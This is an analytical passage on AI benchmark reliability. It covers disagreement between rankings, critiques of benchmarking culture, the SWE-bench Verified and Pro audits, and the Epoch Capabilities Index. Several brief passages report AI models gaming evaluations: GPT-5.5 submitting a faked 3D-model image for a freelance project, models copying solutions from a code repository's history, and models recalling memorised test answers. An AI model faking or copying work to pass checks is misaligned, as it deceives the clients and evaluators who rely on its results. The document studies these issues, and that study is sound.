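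Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. The rankings differed, even between benchmarks for similar skills. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore ranked a pair of models in opposite orders $(1 - 0.52)/2 = 24\%$ of the time on average.

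Some of this disagreement comes from unequal preparation. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out that developers increasingly train models on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks. This differs from leaking the test questions, and they do not consider it cheating. Similarly, pupils who practise one exam format do better on that exam than equally able pupils who haven't practised it, but they lose the advantage when the format changes.

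Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every model the same preparation by training it on examples from each benchmark before the test. They report that the average agreement rose to 0.76, which halves the share of contradictory verdicts to 12%.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, got a similar effect without a separate set of practice examples. Their method gives a model one solved example from the benchmark, then trains it on the questions without the answers. The model answers each question several times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of school-level mathematics, ranked models very differently before this training and much more similarly afterwards.

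They also applied the method to a family of mathematical models. The original papers had reported that versions with extra training in reasoning beat the basic model by 27 percentage points on average. After every model had trained on the test questions, that lead almost disappeared, although versions trained on the output of a much stronger model kept an advantage. Training on the test questions could inflate the scores, so Wang and Heckel checked for this by holding back half of them, and got nearly the same results.

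How much it matters which benchmark is established depends on the user. A company that wants to adapt a model to its own work will train it anyway, so it needs the ranking after practice, which depends less on the choice of benchmark. Someone who uses a chatbot as it comes needs the ordinary scores, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For this person the choice matters a good deal, since about one comparison in four would come out differently on another test. Outsiders cannot give equal practice to a model whose developer does not let them train it.

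Disagreement between two benchmarks does not reveal which one is worse. It only removes the reassurance that ImageNot gives for ImageNet.

### When the choice of tasks decides the winner

The title of *The Benchmark Lottery* refers to the luck of being tested on tasks that suit a method. Besides the SuperGLUE experiment, in which six different models could come first depending on the tasks chosen, the paper examines a benchmark of 19 image tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and spatial tasks such as counting objects or estimating distances. Among 32 models, a different one came first in each group. Rankings on single tasks had an average Kendall's tau of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. On a benchmark for models that handle very long inputs, four versions that each left out one task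 produced three different winners.

Similar problems affect newer tests. AI agents are expensive to evaluate, and one way to save money is to run them on a random selection of tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that such selections usually preserve the order of the agents fairly well. In the worst case, on a scientific programming test, the correlation with the full ranking was −0.19, which means the selection tended slightly to reverse the order.

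These results are compatible with ImageNot. Salaudeen and Hardt changed the pictures but kept the task of assigning each picture to one category, and they mostly compared very different designs. *The Benchmark Lottery* changed the tasks themselves and often compared similar models. Many of the 55 models in the SuperGLUE experiment were slight variants of a single design, and a small shift in the average can reorder such models.

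A change in the top-ranked model also does not necessarily matter much. If the top five models are almost equally good, a researcher who picks the wrong one loses little. The paper reports how often the order changes but does not estimate how much worse the chosen model would be for someone who needed the other tasks. A large loss is more of a concern with the image benchmark than with SuperGLUE, because a model can be good at recognising objects and poor at counting them, or the reverse.

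The lottery therefore weakens the claim that an established benchmark is harmless, but it does not identify a better one, because any rival would also consist of tasks that somebody chose. Researchers should report results on each task separately, so that readers can give most weight to the tasks they care about.

### Tests that agree and are all wrong

Even if an established measure agrees perfectly with its rivals, they may all share the same flaw. BLEU and chrF both compare the letters or words of a translation with those of a reference, so both can give a good paraphrase a low score. In the Microsoft data on parliamentary discussions, BLEU agreed with the human ratings in 61.5% of comparisons and chrF in 57.7%, not far from guessing. The other metrics that compare text directly also did much worse there than on the full set of pairs. Someone who had checked BLEU only against metrics of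 this type, and not against human ratings, might have found broad agreement and concluded that BLEU was reliable. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that comparing text directly works badly for spoken language, where a fluent reference may look quite different from the halting original.

Agreement between two tests is therefore good evidence about an ability only to the extent that the tests could have disagreed about it. ImageNot is a strong check on whether ImageNet's ranking depends on its particular categories, careful labels or dog breeds, but it can't show whether naming a single object is a good measure of seeing, because it uses the same task. ImageNet's pictures are also unusually easy in one respect. Shirali and Hardt conclude in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that the people who picked them by eye tended to choose stereotypical examples of each category.

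Language benchmarks give clearer cases. According to *The Benchmark Lottery*, seven of the eight tasks in GLUE require a model to compare two or more pieces of text, which favours designs that read both at once. Any rival with similar tasks would favour the same designs. The paper also mentions SNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often find the right answer from one of the two sentences alone, because the people who wrote them had telltale habits. A second dataset from writers with the same habits would probably have had the same flaw and confirmed the ranking.

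Evidence of construct validity thus has to come from outside the family of tests. In translation, bilingual people can provide it by judging the output, but they have to be chosen with care. Kocmi and colleagues cite a finding that untrained raters in earlier WMT contests preferred literal translations and were less reliable than some automatic metrics. Nobody has an equally direct standard for general reasoning, which developers claim to measure with tests such as GPQA Diamond. It is therefore hard to prove either that such a test is worse than its rivals or that it is good enough.

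## Whether the field is locked in to benchmarking itself

Researchers can replace a benchmark without changing how they judge AI. A laboratory that moves from MMLU to GPQA Diamond still gives every system a fixed set of tasks, lets a program grade the answers and reports one headline number. Some critics think the field is stuck with this procedure, whichever test it uses. Even *Benchmarking is Broken*, by Cheng and colleagues, proposes replacing current practice with a single, better-run benchmarking framework. The critics' claim is harder to test than one about a particular benchmark, because there is only one field of AI research and most of it works this way.

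### The monoculture argument

Koch and Peterson make the most detailed case, arguing that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" devoted to ever-larger neural networks.

They start by arguing that a benchmark usually rewards accuracy alone. Scientists ordinarily weigh many qualities in a new method, such as whether it is simple, cheap to run or possible to explain, and they form their opinions slowly through peer review and citation. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of accuracy have largely replaced these graphs.

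Despite this narrow measure, the field stayed varied for about 25 years after DARPA's first competition. Several families of methods were popular at different times, including decision trees, Bayesian models, neural networks and support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the widest gap between them. Koch and Peterson say this variety lasted because data and computing power were scarce, so the methods reached similar accuracy, and because reviewers and theorists still cared about other qualities. Benchmarking alone therefore cannot explain the monoculture, and Koch and Peterson do not claim that it does.

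The balance changed when graphics processors and large labelled datasets became available. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, had 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with 10,000 in its 1989 forerunner. According to Koch and Peterson, rival methods gained less accuracy from extra data and computing. From then on, the safest way to get a publishable score was to enlarge or adjust the best existing network. Companies with a lot of data and computers had the same incentive. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that with this approach "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

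The last step is that other methods lost support. Koch and Peterson searched for keywords linked to five approaches in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, and estimated how fast papers on each approach appeared. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while research on the others stayed roughly level. In a fast-growing field, level output means a shrinking share, so it is fair to say that these methods became marginal, though researchers did not abandon them. The counts cannot show why this happened, because they would look the same if neural networks were better at what most people wanted. The interviews are better evidence of motive, since researchers and managers described the incentives themselves, but they cannot show what the field would have done under other rules.

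A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarking and neural networks as supporting each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and large networks excel at it. Large networks are so hard to understand that reviewers and theorists have little to say about them, which leaves benchmarks as the main way to judge them. This feedback would lock the field in to benchmarking as well as to neural networks. But an opaque model has to be tested in some way, not necessarily on a fixed set of tasks with a single score. Koch and Peterson mention Chatbot Arena, whose voters probably weigh several qualities at once, although nobody knows which.

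### Ideas that arrive too early

Lotfi and colleagues are more concerned with what the field may have lost. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. Bones that once worked the jaw, for example, became part of the mammalian middle ear. A scientific idea can also prove useful for something its inventor never considered, but only if somebody keeps working on it until then. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" because ideas that do not yet score well lose support. Someone with a new approach has to develop it and also match established methods that have had years of tuning.

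This is plausible, but their historical examples support it less well than they suggest. In the late 1990s, support vector machines outperformed neural networks on the tests of the day, and researchers switched to them. Lotfi and colleagues call this sensible at the time but misleading, since neural networks later took over. But researchers had reasons to switch besides benchmarks. Koch and Peterson report that neural networks were slow and unreliable to train, while support vector machines came with attractive mathematical guarantees. A field that gave more weight to theory might have dropped neural networks even sooner.

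Neural networks had suffered a worse setback before benchmarking began. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* proved that the simple networks of the time could not solve a certain class of problems, and interest did not recover until the 1980s. Under benchmarking, the later recovery was quick once the hardware and data were available. Researchers showed in 2007 that graphics processors could greatly speed up training, ImageNet appeared in 2009, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. If more people had been working on neural networks, somebody might have tried graphics processors earlier, but there is no direct evidence of that.

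Machine translation is a similar case. Researchers had published a neural approach by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually showed neural systems were better, and that these systems first needed better computers, data and training methods. Blaming benchmarks for the delay would require evidence that more support for neural research in the 2000s would have produced a good translator sooner.

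Translation research also provides a counterexample. It produced the attention mechanism, which lets a network weight the words of a text by how much they matter at each step. Attention led to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then to AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Lotfi and colleagues credit this to a community that kept its own standards of evaluation. Yet nearly every machine translation paper in those years reported a BLEU score, so a community that relied heavily on one metric still produced an idea of great value to other fields.

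Their third example is the 2014 paper "Generative Adversarial Nets", in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. "Generative Adversarial Nets" did not claim to produce better images than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. But the conference at most came close to rejecting it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

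All three ideas eventually succeeded, so they are not evidence that the field has lost any others. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe such losses. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species because they do not know which will prove essential. They also cite a study which found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing, though they accept that the price of computing and the influence of industry contributed. The conservation comparison is a good reason to keep some variety, but it does not show how much is worth keeping.

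Lotfi and colleagues are more convincing about safety research. People are still arguing about the standards for calling a system safe or aligned with human values, whereas there is a correct answer to whether a photograph contains a bird. Decades of experience suggest that better scores on questions like the one about the bird usually go with better systems, but nobody has comparable experience with safety scores, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. If the field settles on one of these safety scores too early, researchers may improve the score and neglect what it was meant to represent.

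### Donoho's defence

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) credits benchmarks with much of AI's progress. He describes three practices that matured together: researchers share their data, share code that others can run, and compete on common tasks with a public ranking. A researcher can then repeat another team's experiment within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. Donoho thinks this cycle, rather than any particular method, explains the speed of recent advances.

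Donoho also describes what happens when one practice is missing. In the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, competitors had common data and a ranking but did not widely share their code, so others could not easily build on it. Clinical researchers often cannot share patients' records. Researchers who share data and code but have no common task lack a target that attracts many people to the same problem. Donoho writes that he came to believe competitions are important despite his own inclinations.

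Donoho's evidence consists of examples and almost 50 years of personal experience, not a measured comparison between fields. The fields he admires also received enormous investment, which would have sped up research under most systems of evaluation. Much of his case is also compatible with that of the critics, who object to rewarding a single score but not to sharing data or code. In a reply to Donoho that Lotfi and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht observed that machine learning "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible", meaning goals that researchers can approach by small, measurable improvements.

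One of Donoho's examples shows how easy sharing can create pressure to conform. A biologist who worked with him at first wondered whether to trust Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells. A few meetings later, the message was that no one would take them seriously unless they used it. Donoho had looked at competing packages and concluded that Seurat spread mainly because it was easy to use and its plots were attractive. The pressure to use Seurat is a network effect, but the same ease of use should also make it simple to leave. When anyone can download and run a rival package in an afternoon, a field may converge on a standard quickly without being locked in for long.

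Donoho disagrees with Koch and Peterson about neural networks. His stated opinion is that other methods would have improved in much the same way with equal investment, and he cites later work on a more explainable design that could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012. If he is right, several paths were open, as David requires for path dependence, and which method got the money depended on the entries in one contest. But researchers found the alternative with years of hindsight, and a design that matched AlexNet in 2012 might still have gained less from the next thousandfold increase in computing.

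### AI research before and after benchmarks

The decades before 1987 are the only long period in which AI research did without benchmarks, and their record does not favor loose evaluation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Programs that solved small puzzles failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. Investors later put large sums into expert systems, programs that reasoned from handwritten rules. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered a link between the disease and the patient's sex. By 1984 John McCarthy, another founder, was publicly asking for more rigorous evaluation.

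Informal judgement also held back good ideas. The statistical method that won DARPA's first speech-recognition contests had existed since the 1960s, but linguists dismissed it as "dumb engineering". It needed faster computers and more data, and once those were available, a benchmark showed that it could outperform methods with better theoretical credentials.

Weak computers would have limited the early field under any system of evaluation, though, and the critics do not want to go back to it. They want something closer to the 1990s and 2000s, when researchers used benchmarks alongside theory and more demanding peer review, a period Koch and Peterson consider very productive. But that period's variety came partly from a scarcity of data and computing power, which new rules for reviewers would not bring back.

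### Tests that break the old recipe

Since the most familiar tests saturated, evaluators have begun to change the form of their tests. According to Epoch AI, the classic reasoning benchmark has four features: the tasks use only text, the answers are easy to grade, an expert needs no more than several hours, and experts do better than AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI called this recipe obsolete and advised test makers to give up at least one of the features.

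Three of these changes leave the procedure largely intact. Epoch's staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models were right about 40% of the time, and a program could easily grade the answers. A test maker can also set longer tasks, such as writing a compiler as good as the ones programmers use. A third option is to set tasks that no expert has managed, such as unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a computer can check. Results on unsolved problems may not add up to a meaningful accuracy score, but each solution is interesting in itself.

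Giving up easy grading is a bigger change. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the human contestants' work. Epoch suggests using other established forms of judgement, for example by entering AI work for a conference's best-paper award or a short-story prize. The evaluator then does not need to invent a metric, because the profession already has a way of recognising good work.

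The Remote Labor Index is a partial escape from this lock-in. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score is the share of projects that pass.

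When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gives 41.3%, or 99 projects. Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center added a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. It also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other new models $50.

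The Center tried replacing the human evaluators with AI, but the automated grades were far too generous. They overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, although they put the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a three-dimensional model, and an evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the model. The index therefore still depends on human judgement, which makes it more expensive to run than a classic benchmark. It is otherwise conventional, and Scale Labs calls it a benchmark on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page and lists it among the company's other leaderboards.

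FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition, redefines success in programming as a change that the maintainer, the person in charge of a software project, would merge into the code. Maintainers can reject code that works if it is hard to read or will cause trouble later. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering tasks from real projects, but only 29.3% on FrontierCode. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. The tests contain different tasks, so the stricter standard may not account for the whole gap. Fable 5 leads on both, but its score is modestly higher than Opus 4.8's on SWE-Bench Pro and more than double on FrontierCode.

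FrontierCode partly answers Koch and Peterson's complaint about narrow measures, since a maintainer's decision depends on several qualities. But it combines them in one percentage, so readers cannot tell whether a model failed because its code was wrong or untidy. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, instead lists each system's running time beside its pass rate. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4% of the tasks, but Kimi took 61 hours and Opus took 177. The leaderboard still ranks systems by accuracy, but buyers who care about speed can use the running times to choose.

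A few evaluations are even less like benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. Such a result is useful to an employer with similar work, but another organisation would set different tasks and standards, so its results would be hard to compare with Epoch's.

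Most of the new tests thus extend benchmarking, keeping the fixed tasks and the headline number but using more realistic work or a better judge. Test makers made these changes one at a time, without waiting for the field to agree, so benchmarking is less rigid than the lock-in claim implies. The headline number may have survived for reasons unrelated to measurement. Baack and colleagues argue that the benchmarks companies highlight in release announcements serve mainly as flexible marketing material, and a single high percentage suits that purpose well.

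### Which of the five checks can be run

Researchers could check whether benchmarking has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Reviewers, funders and customers all know how to read a score, so a researcher who offers none has to persuade them another way. Still, one of the main machine-learning conferences published a paper by Lotfi and colleagues that contains no benchmark results, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* does not require submissions to beat existing scores. Researchers can also report human judgements or running costs beside a score, so they rarely have to choose between benchmarking and its alternatives.

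Some parts of benchmarking have alternatives, such as using human evaluators instead of automatic grading. The only large precedent in AI for doing without benchmarking altogether is the period before 1987, and few people would want to return to it.

Researchers cannot check whether benchmarking is inferior in the way they can check a single test. They compared ImageNet with a rival by retraining nine old model designs on different pictures, but they cannot rerun thirty years of careers, funding and hardware development under different rules. The answer would also depend on what people want from research. Koch and Peterson point out that biologists still do not understand how proteins fold, even though AlphaFold largely solved the task of predicting a protein's shape. They call the question of whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge "unanswerable".

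Without that comparison, nobody can have known that benchmarking was inferior, although many people have known its faults. In a 2017 award speech at a leading conference, Recht and Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers could not explain why their methods worked. Yann LeCun replied that sticking to methods with a good theory when others work better is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Well-informed people disagreed about the trade-off, so the field was not ignoring a known error.

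Some remedies are still feasible. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark results and accept the best from each list, and that funders support unfashionable work for a limited time. They also suggest choosing partly at random among submissions of nearly equal merit. No one has shown that the benefits of these measures would outweigh the drawbacks, but random selection could help test this. A funder could choose by lot among equally good proposals, some with benchmark targets and some without, and compare what the two groups produced after ten years.

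## How evaluation practice leaves an established measure

A field escapes from an established measure when most of the measure's users move to another one and stay there. The new measure need not be better. In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to switch from SWE-bench Verified, a faulty coding test it had produced, to a harder one called SWE-bench Pro. Some months later it audited SWE-bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

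An established test can fall out of use in four main ways. It can stop being useful to the people who report it. Its maker or a prominent user can abandon it first and hope that others follow. A statistical method can carry old results over to new tests, which makes switching easier. Or the test's owner can replace it on a schedule, even if nobody has complained.

### When a test no longer shows a lead

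A developer announcing a model wants to show that it beats its rivals. Suppose the new model scores 97% on a 500-question test and the best rival scores 96%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so readers cannot tell whether the lead is real, and no future model can beat this one by more than 3 points. The developer loses almost nothing by dropping the test, whether or not other companies keep using it. GSM8K and HumanEval nearly disappeared from developers' reports in this way by 2025, without anyone organising the change.

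A misleading test is harder to abandon while scores can still rise. Suppose a new model gains 8 points on a coding benchmark, 3 because it programs better and 5 because its training data contained more of the answers. The developer can advertise all 8, and outsiders cannot tell how much came from each cause. If the developer drops the test, it gives up that advertisement while its rivals keep theirs. Customers and researchers might be better off if every company stopped using the test, but each company would prefer that its rivals stop first. Similarly, machine translation researchers could still publish a higher BLEU score whether or not human readers would have noticed the difference.

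Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified fit this account. R&D World (2026) collected them from the company's documents in June 2026, four months after OpenAI rejected the test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, Claude Mythos Preview 93.9% and Claude Mythos 5 95.5%. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 is about four standard errors, so Anthropic could still use the test to show progress. The gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 is only about one standard error. Anthropic's next models will have little room to improve on these scores, which will give the company its own reason to stop reporting them.

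While an established benchmark remains in use, a rising score can mislead buyers. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the research organisation METR, found that software maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests would have rejected many of them. The study had only four reviewers, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and covered 95 of its 500 tasks. METR had to recruit the reviewers by email and pay them by the hour, whereas anyone can read a new top score for free.

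Developers therefore reliably but slowly abandon a benchmark that has lost its value, and its quality has little to do with their decision. They leave good and bad tests alike when scores approach the maximum, and they may move to any test on which they can show a lead.

### From GLUE to SuperGLUE

The makers of a test can sometimes move its users to a new one before all its scores reach the maximum. By 2019 language models were doing so well on GLUE that several of the people who built it produced a successor, SuperGLUE. It kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and added others on which people still did much better than existing models. Like GLUE, it had several tasks, one overall score and a public leaderboard.

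GLUE's makers had two advantages over an outside critic. Researchers already knew them, so when they announced that GLUE was finished, everyone learned at once where others were likely to go. In the earlier example of two laboratories, neither would move unless it thought the other was likely to follow, and a public announcement can raise that expectation across a whole field. The makers also lost little, because they would get the credit whichever test researchers used.

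SuperGLUE restored the spread between good models, but only briefly. The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?* reports that it was released in August 2019 and that systems from Google and Microsoft had passed its human baseline by early 2021. SuperGLUE also still averaged unlike tasks into one score. A benchmark maker who wants to keep users has reason to preserve the familiar design, including its weaknesses.

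### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself a corrected version of an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, which was released in 2023 and built from real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before a programmer fixed it, then changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade the change. Some of those tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500.

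For the audit that OpenAI published in February 2026, engineers looked again at 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details specific to one solution. One task, from a project called pylint, is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of Python's type labels. The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for work the description didn't request. For instance, a task from the mathematics package SymPy describes one fault in a function, but the human programmer had fixed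 three at once and the tests cover all of them. The other seven tasks had various problems.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, still well above Epoch AI's earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

The second part of the audit examined whether models had been exposed to the benchmark in training. OpenAI had become suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that this setting was added in about version 4.1 of the software.

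OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the answers and could change its approach over as many as 15 turns per task, while another model judged how much the replies revealed. All three models reproduced the human solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. For one task, Gemini did so from the identification number alone, including the line numbers of the change.

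Those replies are hard to explain unless the models had seen the material in training. It is less clear how much this exposure raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it did not publish the size of the effect or the number of tasks that showed strong signs of exposure.

Anthropic's later scores allow a rough check of OpenAI's review. If the 82 faulty tasks were nearly impossible to solve from their descriptions, a model relying only on those descriptions could hardly score more than 84%. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, or about 22 failures in 500, so it must have passed at least 59 or 60 of the 82. It may have remembered the hidden details or become good at guessing what a project's programmers would do, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, which is a good reason not to treat it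 as a measure of programming ability.

OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests were too strict and rejected good work, while METR found from maintainers' reviews that the tests also passed many changes a project would not accept. These errors push the score in opposite directions, so correcting only one kind could make it less accurate.

### The search for a successor

SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI used the same procedure to question models about these tasks and found fewer and milder signs of exposure. No model could recite a complete solution. OpenAI therefore recommended the benchmark, though it had evidently not yet examined the tasks as closely as those of SWE-bench Verified.

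*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised doubts the day after OpenAI's recommendation. One participant in the discussion had audited the full set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, mostly because the descriptions were ambiguous or the tests too narrow. The participant had reported the problem to the benchmark's makers but received no reply.

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's own later audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of them as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description asks for one space where the hidden test expects two. OpenAI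 withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and named no replacement.

By then, OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike SWE-bench Pro. The best published score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and Anthropic held the top score, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%. But the independent audit on LessWrong had reached a similar conclusion to OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis had also removed the benchmark from its index of coding agents in mid-June, because some models had copied the solution from a project's stored history instead of working it out.

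Artificial Analysis replaced the old test with one called DeepSWE, and the ranking of the agents changed. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Companies therefore have a lot at stake in the choice of a successor, and they are unlikely to agree on one just because the old test is bad.

Other organisations only partly followed OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that developers were shifting to the newer test, and the center moved its own public dashboard to it. Anthropic reported results on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026. For programming, the text of its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites neither and uses FrontierCode instead. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still publishes results on it. It had rebuilt its software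 for the test and rerun the main models on February 12, eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, and switching tests would have wasted much of that work.

By mid-2026, SWE-bench Verified had lost its standing, but some still used it, and those who had left had not all moved to the same replacement. A prominent company can discredit a test by publishing evidence more easily than it can get competitors to accept a new one.

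### Carrying old scores over to new tests

Abandoning a benchmark means losing comparisons with its old scores. A method for converting scores between benchmarks reduces this loss. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so tracking progress over a longer period requires combining several of them. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

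Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. It applies the formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and gives each benchmark $b$ a slope $\alpha_b$ as well as a difficulty $D_b$. For a model $m$ with capability $C_m$, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

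A model whose capability $C_m$ equals a benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ should score 50%. The odds of success, which are the score divided by the share of failures, equal $e^{\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}$, where $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply the score rises with capability. The odds make it easy to see how two models without a common test can be compared.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. A third model scored 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Its odds of a correct answer were therefore 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, which is 16 times lower on the hard test. If both tests have a slope of 1, the same factor applies to every model.

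| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 6% (estimated) |
| Model that took both | 80% | 20% |
| New model | 94% (estimated) | 50% |

The old model's even odds on the easy test become 1 to 16 on the hard one, or about 6%. The new model's even odds on the hard test become 16 to 1 on the easy one, or about 94%. The new model is therefore ahead by $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$ units of capability.

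Real benchmarks have different slopes, and estimating them takes several models with scores on both tests. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and sets the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

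The original study had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitted statistical model explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

Ho and colleagues also compared the index with the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The index predicted 85% of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale) among models left out of the fit, while the median single benchmark predicted 62%. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench each predicted it less accurately than guessing the average would have. These comparisons involve few models, but they suggest that a combination of tests is a more reliable guide than one popular test.

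With such an index, researchers can stop running an old test and still use its results. In the earlier example of 100 researchers on one benchmark, a converter that preserved about 84% of the value of each comparison was enough for one researcher to leave without the others. Nobody has measured how much of that value the ECI preserves, which depends on whether reviewers and customers accept an estimated comparison in place of a score on a test they know.

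### What conversion cannot repair

Faults in the benchmarks carry over to the index. In the example with three models, suppose the one that took both tests had seen some of the easy questions in training and would otherwise have scored 70% on that test. Without that contamination, its odds of answering correctly would have been only about 9 times worse on the hard test, and the gap between the old and new models would shrink from 2.8 units to 2.2. One contaminated score therefore distorts the comparison between the other two models, even though neither was contaminated. The real index uses many more scores, so a single bad one does less damage, but they can all be biased in the same direction. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimise for benchmarks and that the index may then overrate their models.

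Conversion is also least reliable for new benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, a wide range of difficulty estimates fits the results about equally well, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. A new benchmark is therefore poorly linked to the old ones while its makers are trying to attract users.

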